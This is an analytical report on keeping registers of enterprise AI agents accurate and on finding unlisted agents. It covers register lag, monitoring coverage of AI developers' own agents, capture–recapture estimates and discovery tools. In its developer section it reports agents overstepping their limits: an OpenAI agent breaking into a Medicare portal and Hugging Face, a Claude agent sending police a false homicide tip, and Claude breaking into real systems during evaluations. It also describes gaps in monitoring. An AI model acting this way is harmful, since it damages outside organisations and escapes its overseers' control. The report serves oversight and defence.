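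Edits come in bursts, and the most frequently edited files contribute most of the gaps, so a median gap of one day does not mean that a typical file changes every day. The files for Claude Code, one of the agents, averaged about six recorded changes each, including the file's creation.

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of file, the "skill", which contains instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. At least 40% of the skills they sampled had changed since their creation, and 55% of the revisions altered a rule or procedure. When they gave 16 models requests that called for a newly added rule, the share of answers that followed the rule was 41 percentage points higher with the new version of the skill than with the old one. More than a third of the revisions carried the signature of an AI agent or other automated account.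 A policy that requires developers to update the register after every change may not work well when a developer didn't make the change.

These are public coding projects, and a company's invoice-processing agent may change much less often. Whether an edit makes an entry wrong also depends on what the entry records. A name and an owner would stay correct after nearly all of these edits, but a description of what the agent does could be wrong within days. The fuller "agent card" that Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted would therefore be harder to keep correct than a basic entry, though more useful.

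An agent can change even if nobody in the organisation edits anything, because the provider may update the model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a system that regularly checks with the provider for a new version.

Entries also become wrong when employees leave. They are supposed to return their laptops, but there is no physical agent to return, and an agent can keep working after its creator has gone. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (August 2025) announced a way to find agents whose creators had left the organisation. Powers and colleagues list several rules Microsoft uses to retire different kinds of agent. When an employee leaves, Microsoft deletes the personal workspace where they built agents with one of its tools. For an agent on an internal website, the rule is that the site must comply with policy, so an agent that nobody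 needs could survive on a site that people still use.

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, warn that agents' permissions in hospitals can persist after the original use has ended. Their figures come from simulations with assumed probabilities, so they don't show how often this happens. Microsoft's numbers suggest that many of its agents are idle. Its 500,000 agents produced about 65,000 responses a day for employees, so even if every response came from a different agent, only about 13% answered anyone on a given day. Some of the others may work in the background or be needed only at the end of the tax year, so they have not necessarily been abandoned.

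### The effect of delay and lifetime

A register can miss many agents even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose employees create 50 long-lived agents a day, and registration takes seven days. At any time, the agents created in the past week are not yet registered, so about 350 running agents are unlisted.

The longer the agents last, the smaller a share 350 is. If employees create 50 agents a day and each runs for the same length of time, the number running settles at 50 times that length in days.

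| Lifetime | Running | Unlisted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 73,000 | 350 | 99.5% |
| 1 year | 18,250 | 350 | 98% |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 350 | 77% |
| 2 days | 100 | 100 | 0% |

A laptop can plausibly last four years, so registering it a week late hardly matters. If agents run for 30 days each, the same delay leaves almost a quarter of the running agents unlisted. If they run for only two days, they have all stopped before anyone registers them, so every entry is out of date from the start.

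Comparing the number of entries with the number of running agents would not reveal the problem. If staff also take seven days to delete a stopped agent's entry, the register of 30-day agents contains 350 stale entries and 1,150 entries for running agents. That makes 1,500 entries for 1,500 running agents.

A periodic count has a different weakness because it misses most short-lived agents. If an agent lives for two days and the organisation counts its agents every 90 days, the chance that a count includes it is 2 ÷ 90, or about 2%. Over those 90 days, employees create 4,500 such agents and the count includes 100. The count is accurate on the day it is taken, but two days later none of those 100 agents is still running.

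Agent sessions can be far shorter than the life of a machine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, although the longest 0.1% of these turns lasted more than 45 minutes. An hourly count would have only a one in 80 chance of catching a session that lasted 45 seconds. But an agent's configuration may last for months, and a register of configurations would need only one entry for thousands of sessions.

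### Do agents leave more traces than servers?

There is a good argument that agents should be easier to track than machines. A forgotten server can sit in a cupboard for years using only electricity, but a working agent has to call a model, usually needs credentials for the systems it acts on, and often runs up a bill. Each of these can leave a central record.

Some platforms can also register an agent automatically. Microsoft's agent-management product, Agent 365, collects each agent's owner, status and other details from the platforms it supports, according to Redmond Channel Partner. For agents built on those platforms, the seven-day delay could shrink to almost nothing. VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* reports that tens of millions of agents appeared in the product's registry within two months of its preview. Lists of laptops do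 not grow that fast. Automatic entries are not always right, though, and Microsoft's IT staff were still checking the inventory and resolving discrepancies in August 2026.

The argument holds best when employees build agents on a few platforms that the company controls, the agents reach models through the company's account, and each agent has its own credentials. In that case, a register of agents could well be more accurate than a list of laptops. The argument is weaker when agents share a key or an employee pays for a personal subscription. An agent that has stopped working but still holds valid credentials makes no model calls, so it can be as hard to notice as a forgotten server in a cupboard.

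Model providers also have records, but these are not a list of agents. Anthropic can see its models' requests to use tools across thousands of customers but cannot reliably group them into sessions, so it analysed nearly a million requests one by one. A provider also sees only the traffic to its own models.

Much of the argument fails for models that run on an employee's own computer, because no outside provider logs the calls or sends a bill. The internet scans for Ollama suggest that running a model locally is common. An agent that works only on files on that computer may leave no central record. If it needs company data, it has to log in somewhere, but the log may show only the employee's name.

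## How well do AI developers track the agents they run themselves?

AI developers should find it easier than other companies to track their own agents. An agent that runs on the developer's own model sends every request through systems the developer controls, so the developer can record all its activity in one place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which record what a model did during a run. Yet in 2026, agents run by Anthropic and OpenAI acted on other organisations' systems, and the companies took weeks or months to notice.

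### Records of runs

Stored transcripts show what an agent did, but not necessarily who owned it or what access it was supposed to have, so they don't amount to a register. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses monitoring and containment at length without mentioning a register of agents, though the company may keep one privately. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring.

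In Anthropic's account, the nearest thing to a register covers training environments, the tasks and settings in which models practise, which have owners as register entries would. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, and repaired environments had to pass a new certification before being used in another training run. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

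A developer with an incomplete list of its agents' runs can miss incidents even when the records exist. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cybersecurity evaluations (tests of a model's hacking ability) in which its model Claude had broken into real systems. To save time, it used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set in which Claude had also had internet access. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January.

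The failure here was in a list of past runs to search, not in a register of agents, and Anthropic had the transcripts all along. The underlying mistake was closer to a wrong entry in such a register, because the evaluations were supposed to run offline but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

In its wider search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, rather than relying on anyone's belief about which runs were online. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that this step flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

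All four took place in evaluations that an outside partner had built, so it is unclear whose register should have listed the agents. Anthropic knew the model, while the partner presumably knew more about the environment. Anthropic now asks such partners to verify before every run that the evaluation is sealed off. Knight Capital needed a similar check on its eight servers. In both cases the recorded state was wrong, and only inspecting the real system would have revealed the error.

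### What share of activity do the monitors cover?

The published figures on monitoring measure different things. Two come from besthub.dev's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, which summarizes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's report assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Another figure comes from a commentary at ai.rud.is (2026) on Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*.

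| Company | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Less than 0.1% of agent traffic escapes automated monitors | Apparently monitoring coverage |
| Anthropic | More than 80% caught in artificial scenarios | Detection, once a monitor is looking |
| Anthropic | 0.2% sampled where the cybersecurity incidents happened | Monitoring coverage of one kind of activity |
| Anthropic | "Most other forms" of internal frontier agent use, after an expansion in August | Monitoring coverage, without a percentage |

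OpenAI's 99.9% and Anthropic's 80% probably measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's monitoring was better. OpenAI's figure is probably the share of traffic that reached a monitor, because a company can count the traffic its monitors never processed but can't easily count the problems they processed and failed to recognise. Anthropic's figure measures how well its monitoring recognised problems, which the company could calculate only because it knew which scenarios contained one.

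A coverage figure also depends on which activity is counted. Suppose a developer has 1 million sessions of internal coding agents and 9 million evaluation runs. Its monitors check 99.9% of the coding sessions and a 0.2% sample of the evaluation runs. The developer could truthfully say that only 0.1% of its coding agents' sessions escape monitoring. Across all 10 million sessions and runs, though, its monitors check 1,017,000, or about 10%.

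Anthropic had a gap of this kind. It monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them perhaps in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the transcripts. With a random 0.2% sample, a problem would have to occur in about 350 transcripts before there was an even chance of the sample including one of them, and the monitor would still have to detect the problem. Such a sample can be used to estimate roughly how common a frequent problem is, but it's a poor way to catch a single break-in.

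Anthropic's later claim to cover "most other forms" of internal frontier agent use is an improvement, but it is hard to say how large. "Most" could mean 60% or 99%. It could refer to kinds of use, in which case a single uncovered kind might account for a large share of the activity. "Frontier" may also exclude agents that run on older or smaller models.

### Two incidents that developers noticed late

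The delays are easiest to compare when the time before detection is separate from the time before the developer told the affected organisation.

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 19 June 2026, Australian time | 18 July 2026 |
| Detection | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Notification | 10 September | By 9 October |
| Action to detection | At most 54 days | 72 days |
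| Detection to notification | At least 29 days | At most 11 days |

#### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the date as 18 June because it was still 18 June in the United States.

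Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports the Australian government's account that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information.

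OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email at 2.12 pm the next day, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

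More than a third of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed after OpenAI had documented the incident. A better register or better monitoring would not have shortened that part of the delay, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and had not yet told the agency.

The earlier part is harder to classify. OpenAI found the breach in its own records, so it had at least recorded the run, but it has not shown whether the agent was listed in a register. It is also unclear whether a monitor checked the run in June. Perhaps no monitor covered it, or one did but missed the intrusion, or staff did not act on an alert. If OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1% includes evaluation and training runs, a monitor probably did cover the agent and miss the problem. If the figure excludes those runs, it has no bearing on this one. The public evidence is not enough to call the incident an inventory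 failure, or to choose between the two kinds of monitoring failure.

Services Australia could not have prevented the breach by keeping a better register of its own agents, because the agent involved belonged to someone else. It could only protect the portal and watch for intruders.

OpenAI was also slow to notice when one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that the intrusion lasted days, and that OpenAI noticed only well after somebody had contained it and alerted the FBI. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the investigation. The report suggests that OpenAI's monitoring either gave staff no timely warning or gave one they didn't act on, but it doesn't show whether the agent was unlisted, unmonitored, or monitored without the intrusion being caught in time.

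#### The Philadelphia tip

The agent in Philadelphia ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had given it the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

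Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the submission to 18 July, and Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) puts it at about 11.30 pm. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. The company had notified each government agency whose website was involved by the time it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

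Anthropic had set up the test and kept its logs, so it knew that it was running agents on live websites. This was therefore not a case of shadow IT, though Anthropic may not have listed this particular agent in any register. Most likely, nobody monitored the run, since Anthropic was generally reviewing only a sample of evaluation transcripts at the time. But outsiders have not been able to rule out that a monitor checked the run and missed the problem.

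Anthropic's instructions barred the agent from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal details and making destructive submissions but, as Bot Mutiny reported, did not forbid it to submit forms. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with these instructions could easily have missed the tip. A register entry that correctly listed the agent's permissions would have had the same gap, though an access reviewer who read it might have asked why an agent visiting random pages needed to submit forms.

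Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip. The search included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and checked for signs of internet access, which this run should have shown, so it is unclear why Anthropic didn't find the tip then. The transcript may not have been among the 481 million, which would mean the search was incomplete. If it was included, Anthropic may have missed the tip or treated it as too minor, because the search was designed to find break-ins and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its October report much less severe.

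After the October report, Anthropic kept live internet access switched off for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This should cover even unlisted evaluations if access is blocked by default. If staff have to switch it off for each evaluation separately, any they overlook will still have access.

### Use that nobody logged

One case in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* comes closer to an unlisted agent. In a section headed "The Agent That Deleted the Jobs", ai.rud.is reports that an employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after a run. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists it as a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

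The agents in this case were clearly unmonitored. They may also have been unlisted, but the missing log doesn't prove that, because the employee could have listed them in another record. The missing log still matters more than a missed alert would. Anthropic could find the Philadelphia tip 72 days late because it had kept the transcript, but no later search can find an agent whose transcript nobody kept.

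Another gap at Anthropic affected chats rather than agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic was using the filters elsewhere but left out this whole group of users. One omission can therefore affect a large amount of activity, but the number of chats is not evidence of how many agents Anthropic fails to list or monitor.

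### What METR could check

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, not because its safeguards were strong. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

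Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, so their criticism of the monitoring is more credible than a company's praise of its own systems. They could not count unlisted agents, though, because reading the report could reveal weaknesses in the monitoring but not any agents that Anthropic itself had overlooked.

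In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. If the access extends to records of all model use, METR could compare them with the transcripts that reach the monitors and calculate the share of recorded use that is monitored. To find unlogged use, like that of the employee mentioned earlier, METR would also need records that don't depend on the logging system, such as how much computing power each team used.

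## How can unlisted agents be found and counted?

Agents leave traces in many records, but no single record covers every agent. An organisation looking for its unlisted agents therefore has to collect several kinds of record, match them into one list, and estimate how many agents appear in none of them.

### What each source can find

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | What it wrongly counts |
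|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors on computers | Running programs, installed tools, settings files | Agents in the cloud, in virtual machines or on personal devices | Leftover files, ordinary scripts that behave like agents |
| Network and model gateway logs | Connections to model services | Local models, traffic that takes another route | Chatbots and simple scripts that call a model |
| Identity systems and permission grants | Accounts, keys and the access that users give to apps | Agents that log in as a person or need no company account | Ordinary apps, access left over from stopped agents |
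| Cloud and software administration interfaces | Agents built on that platform | Agents built anywhere else | Drafts, tests and agents that nobody uses |
| Model providers' keys and bills | Which keys used a model, and how much | Local models, personal subscriptions | Several agents on one key as a single agent |
| Code repositories | Agents' code and instruction files | Scripts that nobody uploaded, agents built without code | Abandoned projects and copies |
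| Traces from agent monitoring tools | The steps of each run | Agents that nobody connected to the tool | Test runs, one agent under two project names |

Sensors on computers give the most detail, but some detect only known products. Microsoft lists about two dozen local agents that its Defender product can find, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. The list does not include agents that employees write themselves, such as an analyst's script.

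Such scripts are hard to find by behaviour alone, because other programs can behave the same way. Canale and Soulis tested a rule that flags any program that keeps an encrypted connection open and also runs commands. They made "behavioural twins" of three test agents by running the same scripts with a connection to an ordinary online service instead of a model. The rule flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks whether the connection goes to a known model service, and it flagged none of them. But it missed an agent that reached its model through a relay, a server that passes requests on, because the relay was not in its catalogue.

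Sensors can also report agents that nobody is using. An earlier version of Agent Detector found traces of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent on a computer where that agent was not installed, because another Copilot product had started to use the same folder. That version also listed two background services, belonging to Claude Desktop and Codex, as active, although those services run whether or not anyone opens the application.

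Network logs can cover machines that have no sensor, but they don't show which program opened a connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they call the same provider. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's tool for finding cloud apps in these logs recognises more than 31,000 apps but none outside its catalogue. A model gateway, which passes agents' requests on to models, keeps better records because it can require a key with every request. Its log is nearly complete only if the company blocks direct connections to model providers, and even then it omits models that run on an employee's own computer.

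Permission grants and bills can reveal agents on machines that the company cannot inspect. When an employee lets an outside agent read their mailbox, the mail system normally records the grant, wherever the agent runs. The grant may remain long after the agent has stopped. A bill is better evidence of recent activity but gives little indication of what was active. For example, heavy use of one API key at 3 am every night could come from an ordinary document-summarising program rather than an agent. If an employee pays for a personal subscription, the only trace may be an expenses claim.

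Searching code repositories turns up many abandoned experiments, but it can also find what sensors miss. For example, Agent Detector reads the MCP settings in a user's profile but not those inside project folders, which a repository search would find.

### Matching the records

Adding up the totals from all these sources would count many agents several times. To get one list, an analyst has to match the records:

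1. Choose what counts as one agent. Microsoft's Defender counts each combination of user, device and product. Claude Code in 15 project folders is one agent by this rule, but the same person's Claude Code on a second laptop is another. A cloud platform may use a different unit.
2. Take records from the same period, and keep one per agent from each source. Microsoft warns that its table of agents stores repeated snapshots, so counting its rows would greatly inflate the total.
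3. Put the details into a common form. "j.smith", "Jane Smith" and employee 4471 may be the same person.
4. Match records that share an identifier belonging to one agent only, such as a credential that no other agent uses.
5. Compare the remaining records on several details at once. Defender's entries include the device, user, process, and the times when it first saw and last updated the agent, according to Microsoft. If a gateway log shows a request from the same device and user at the right time, the two records probably describe the same agent.
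6. Check doubtful matches by hand, and note which sources found each agent.
7. Compare the combined list with the register. An entry that matches no agent is not necessarily stale, because every source may have missed a running agent.

Shared keys make agents much harder to count. Suppose three agents on three laptops use the same key. The sensors find three agents, and the gateway log shows one key. An analyst who matches records by key alone will count one agent, while an analyst who treats the key as another agent will count four. To count three, the analyst needs a log of which laptop used the key and when.

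Analysts can undercount or overcount agents that log in with human accounts. They may count two agents as one if both log in as Jane Smith. If Jane and a colleague share an agent that logs in as whoever started it, the agent appears under two names and may be counted twice.

People can be far easier to match across records than agents, which have no identification number that every source records. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, linked four Norwegian registers of deaths at work, all of which used the 11-digit identification number that permanent residents of Norway have. A few records had a faulty or incomplete number, which the researchers corrected using details such as name, sex and date of birth.

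### The registry comparison in AI Trust OS

Software can automate the comparison with the register. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this continuously. The software reads traces, the records of an AI system's model calls and other steps, from the monitoring tools LangSmith and Datadog. Each trace identifies the system that produced it, and the software looks for that identifier in the register. If it finds no match, it creates an entry marked as automatically discovered and asks an administrator to review it.

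Bandara and colleagues report one run of their system, on 6 April 2026, in what they call a "representative" workspace of a company named Acme Financial Services. The run found an undeclared model in production, with no recorded owner or risk rating. The system found this model by checking Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, rather than by checking traces. Bedrock offered 31 models, four of which were active in the workspace, and one of those four was missing from the register. A separate check of 2,847 traces found personal data that should have been removed, but they don't report that the traces revealed any unregistered system.

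On the published evidence, the trace comparison is therefore still a proposal, although Bandara and colleagues describe its implementation in detail. The Bedrock check did find a classification model, but that is not necessarily an agent. Nobody had an independent count of the AI systems in the workspace, so the run cannot give a detection rate. Acme is a traditional name for an invented company, so the workspace may have been a demonstration.

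Discovery from traces can miss AI systems, although Bandara and colleagues claim that it eliminates unknown ones. An AI system sends traces to LangSmith or Datadog only after a developer has connected it, and a developer who skipped the register may well have skipped that step too. The comparison also depends on good identifiers. A renamed project would look like a new system, and two agents that report under one project name would look like one.

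### Estimating what every source missed

Even a perfectly matched list leaves out agents that no source detected. Ecologists have long had a similar problem counting fish, and they solve it with *capture–recapture*, which estimates the whole population from the overlap between two samples.

Suppose source A finds 600 agents, source B finds 500, and 400 of these are the same agents. A found 400 of B's 500, or 80%. If A also found 80% of all agents, then its 600 are 80% of the total, and the total is 750:

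Estimated total = found by A × found by B ÷ found by both = 600 × 500 ÷ 400 = 750

Together the two sources found 600 + 500 − 400 = 700 different agents, so about 50 remain unseen.

This method worked in the Norwegian study. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246 deaths in total. The two registers together contained 214, so the estimate implied that they had missed 32. When Gjertsen and colleagues added two registers of compensation claims, they found exactly 32 more.

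The exact match was partly luck. The 95% confidence interval ran from 216 to 279, and a different pair of registers gave an estimate of 265. Some deaths may also have been missing from all four registers, in which case 246 is too low.

Agents can easily violate all the assumptions behind the formula. *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2017) sets out these assumptions before using more advanced versions of the formula to estimate how many internet addresses were in use.

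| Assumption | How agents can violate it | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst can match every agent across sources | The analyst misses some true matches | Too high |
| Both sources sample the same population | Agents start and stop between the two counts | Too high |
| Every agent is equally likely to be found | Both sources find commercial products more easily than scripts | Too low |
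| Being in one source does not affect the chance of being in the other | One discovery tool passes its findings to another | Too low |

If the analyst overlooked 80 of the 400 true matches, that alone would raise the estimate from 750 to about 938. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, gives both missed matches and movement between the two counts as reasons its estimates might be too high. For agents that run for only a few days, the two sources should cover the same days.

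The formula also leaves out anything that neither source could ever detect. Zander and colleagues give the example of a printer behind a firewall that never contacts the internet or answers a request from it. A similar case might be an agent that runs on a personal laptop with a local model. The estimate stays at 750 no matter how many of these there are.

### Sources that find the same agents

If the estimate is wrong, it is most likely too low, because an agent that is hard for one source to detect is often hard for the others. Suppose the company really has 1,250 agents, of which 500 are well-known products and 750 are home-made scripts. Both sources are good at finding products but bad at finding scripts.

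| | Products | Scripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 500 | 750 | 1,250 |
| Found by A | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Found by B | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Found by both | 384 | 16 | 400 |
| Found by neither | 4 | 546 | 550 |

The company again finds 600 agents with A, 500 with B and 400 with both, so it again estimates a total of 750 agents, with 50 unseen. In fact 550 are unseen, nearly all of them scripts. The estimate assumes that A finds 80% of all agents because it finds 80% of B's, but A finds only 48% of all agents. Its rate is higher among B's agents because most of them are products, which A finds easily.

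If the company can tell products from scripts, it can apply the formula to each group separately. This gives 480 × 400 ÷ 384 = 500 products and 120 × 100 ÷ 16 = 750 scripts, and both are correct. But the script estimate depends on only 16 matches, and it would have doubled to 1,500 if the analyst had missed eight of them.

Sources that specialise in different agents cause the opposite error. Suppose a laptop sensor and a cloud platform each find 300 agents, with only ten in common. The formula gives a total of 9,000, although the two sources may together have found nearly every agent that exists. Sources that work well together for finding agents can therefore give a poor estimate of how many remain.

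The formula fails completely when two lists come from the same discovery process. Microsoft (2026) announced that its inventory of local agents would be available in both Defender and Intune, its device-management service, through the Agent 365 registry. Both products would show the same local agents, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missing agents.

Partial copying is harder to notice. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined it in estimates of problem drug use in England, where police and probation services refer people to treatment. A person referred from one service to another appears on both lists, but that match is no evidence of how many people both services missed. In the example where A lists 600 agents, B lists 500 and 400 are on both lists, suppose 100 of the matches exist only because A sent them to B. B then found 400 agents by itself,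 300 of which A also found. The estimate becomes 600 × 400 ÷ 300 = 800, so 100 agents are unseen instead of 50.

With three or more sources, statisticians can allow for some of these connections. Zander and colleagues did this with nine sources, which together contained 842 million internet addresses, and estimated that about 1.2 billion were in use at the end of 2014. They also tested the method on seven networks for which they had usage figures from another source. The estimates were close to those figures, and usually much closer than the counts of observed addresses. This is encouraging for counting agents because it shows that the method, which is also used to count fish, can work on computer networks.

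More sources do not guarantee a good estimate. Jones and colleagues used three lists that contained about 193,000 drug users in total. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Experts could reject the highest figure as implausible because surveys and death records gave them some idea of the true number. A company has less evidence of how many agents it has, so it should publish a range and explain how its sources depend on each other. If the sources tend to miss the same agents, a two-source estimate is best read as a rough minimum.

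### Planted agents

A more direct test is to plant harmless unregistered agents. The organiser starts a known number of them without telling the people who run discovery, then records how many agents they find and how long it takes to find each one. The agents should use dummy data and have no access to anything valuable. The organiser also needs to keep a private list of them and switch them all off afterwards, so that the test doesn't add to the company's unlisted agents.

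A useful test of a discovery tool would plant commercial products, home-made scripts and cloud agents, some using shared keys and some using employees' accounts. It should also include harmless programs that resemble agents, to measure false alarms. Otherwise, a tool that flagged every program would appear to succeed because it found all the planted agents, even though it couldn't distinguish them from other software.

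Suppose the organiser plants 40 agents, and the discovery team finds 24 (60%) within a day and 30 (75%) within a week. With only 40 planted agents, the 95% confidence interval for the weekly detection rate runs from about 59% to 87%. If the team also found 600 real agents that week, and real agents are as easy to find as planted ones, the company has about 800 real agents. Real agents may well be harder to find, because the organiser can plant only the kinds of agent they have thought of.

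Canale and Soulis ran a small test of this kind five times on one Windows laptop, using 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in at least three of the five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. Two simpler rules based on behaviour found nine and ten agents, and each flagged four harmless workloads.

Agent Detector found all 12 agents in the test, but a perfect score on so few agents is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the tool after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when it was easiest to detect. In separate tests, Agent Detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, and another inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop.

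The timing experiments are probably more useful to a company than the overall score. One agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection in between. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans (38%). Five hourly scans would have about a 90% chance of finding an agent like this if it worked all day and the scans were independent. But regular scans can keep falling in the gaps between an agent's calls. In a repeat of the main test with administrator rights, all five runs missed this agent for that reason. Varying the time of each scan should help.

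Agents that stayed connected could be even harder to identify. Some model providers share network addresses with unrelated services, so Agent Detector relies on the computer's temporary record of recent domain name lookups. For the four such providers that Canale and Soulis tested, Agent Detector could no longer identify the connection after about five minutes, although the agent was still connected. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent, and more hourly scans would help little unless the agent reconnected.

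Canale and Soulis built the detector they tested, so none of this is an independent evaluation. They compared the designs of commercial discovery methods but did not run any commercial product through the same test. Vendors' own counts, such as CrowdStrike's 18,000 agents at one company, can't show how accurate their products are, because nobody knew the true total. A company choosing between discovery products could learn more by planting the same set of agents during each product's trial.

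## What keeps a register accurate, and which controls work without one?

A search for unlisted agents corrects the register once, but the register starts becoming outdated again the next day. To keep it accurate, an organisation has to tie updates to events that happen anyway, such as a developer asking for a key or an employee leaving. Different mechanisms correct different errors, and any of them can fail.

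### Mechanisms and how they fail

The most direct way to keep a register accurate is to require registration before an agent can get credentials. The service that issues keys and passwords gives them only to agents listed in the register, so a developer has to register an agent to make it work. This reduces unlisted agents, but it fails when an agent can use somebody else's credentials. Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives agents their own accounts, called "agent identities". EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that access rules aimed at those identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, so a company needs separate rules for that case. Agents can also share an identity. In Microsoft's Foundry development platform, all the agents in a project use one identity until somebody publishes them, according to Microsoft.

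Automatic registration also reduces the number of unlisted agents, including those whose developers would never fill in a form. Discovery software creates an entry as soon as it detects an agent, as in the design by Bandara and colleagues. Columbus describes a CrowdStrike demonstration in which the software found an engineer's Claude agent and enrolled it with the company's identity service without human involvement. But software can't detect why somebody built an agent, so the entry may lack a purpose or a responsible owner. Staff may also mistake an entry for approval. Combining discovery with credentials, as CrowdStrike does, risks giving a trusted identity to an agent that nobody has vetted. It would be safer to mark automatic entries as provisional and give those agents no new access.

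A register has fewer stale entries if each entry expires unless the agent renews it, because an agent that has stopped can't renew its own. This fails if a separate script keeps renewing a stopped agent's entry, or if a running agent misses a renewal and its entry expires. Microsoft applies the same idea to permissions. An agent's access can have an end date, and its sponsor, the person accountable for the agent, gets a warning beforehand. If the sponsor does nothing, the access lapses.

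Repeatedly comparing an agent's recorded configuration with its observed one reduces wrong entries. This fails if the software resolves every difference by copying the observed state into the register. If somebody mistakenly gives an agent access to payroll, for example, copying corrects the entry but doesn't remove the access. A person has to decide whether the record or the agent is wrong, and that person will stop reading the alerts if there are hundreds of trivial ones a week.

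Requiring named owners to reconfirm their agents leaves fewer register entries with the wrong owner and fewer agents that nobody needs. In May 2026, a Microsoft employee told a customer on the event page of Emily_Perina (2026) that companies still handled these reviews manually. EntraDiff has since recorded a preview feature for periodic reconfirmation.

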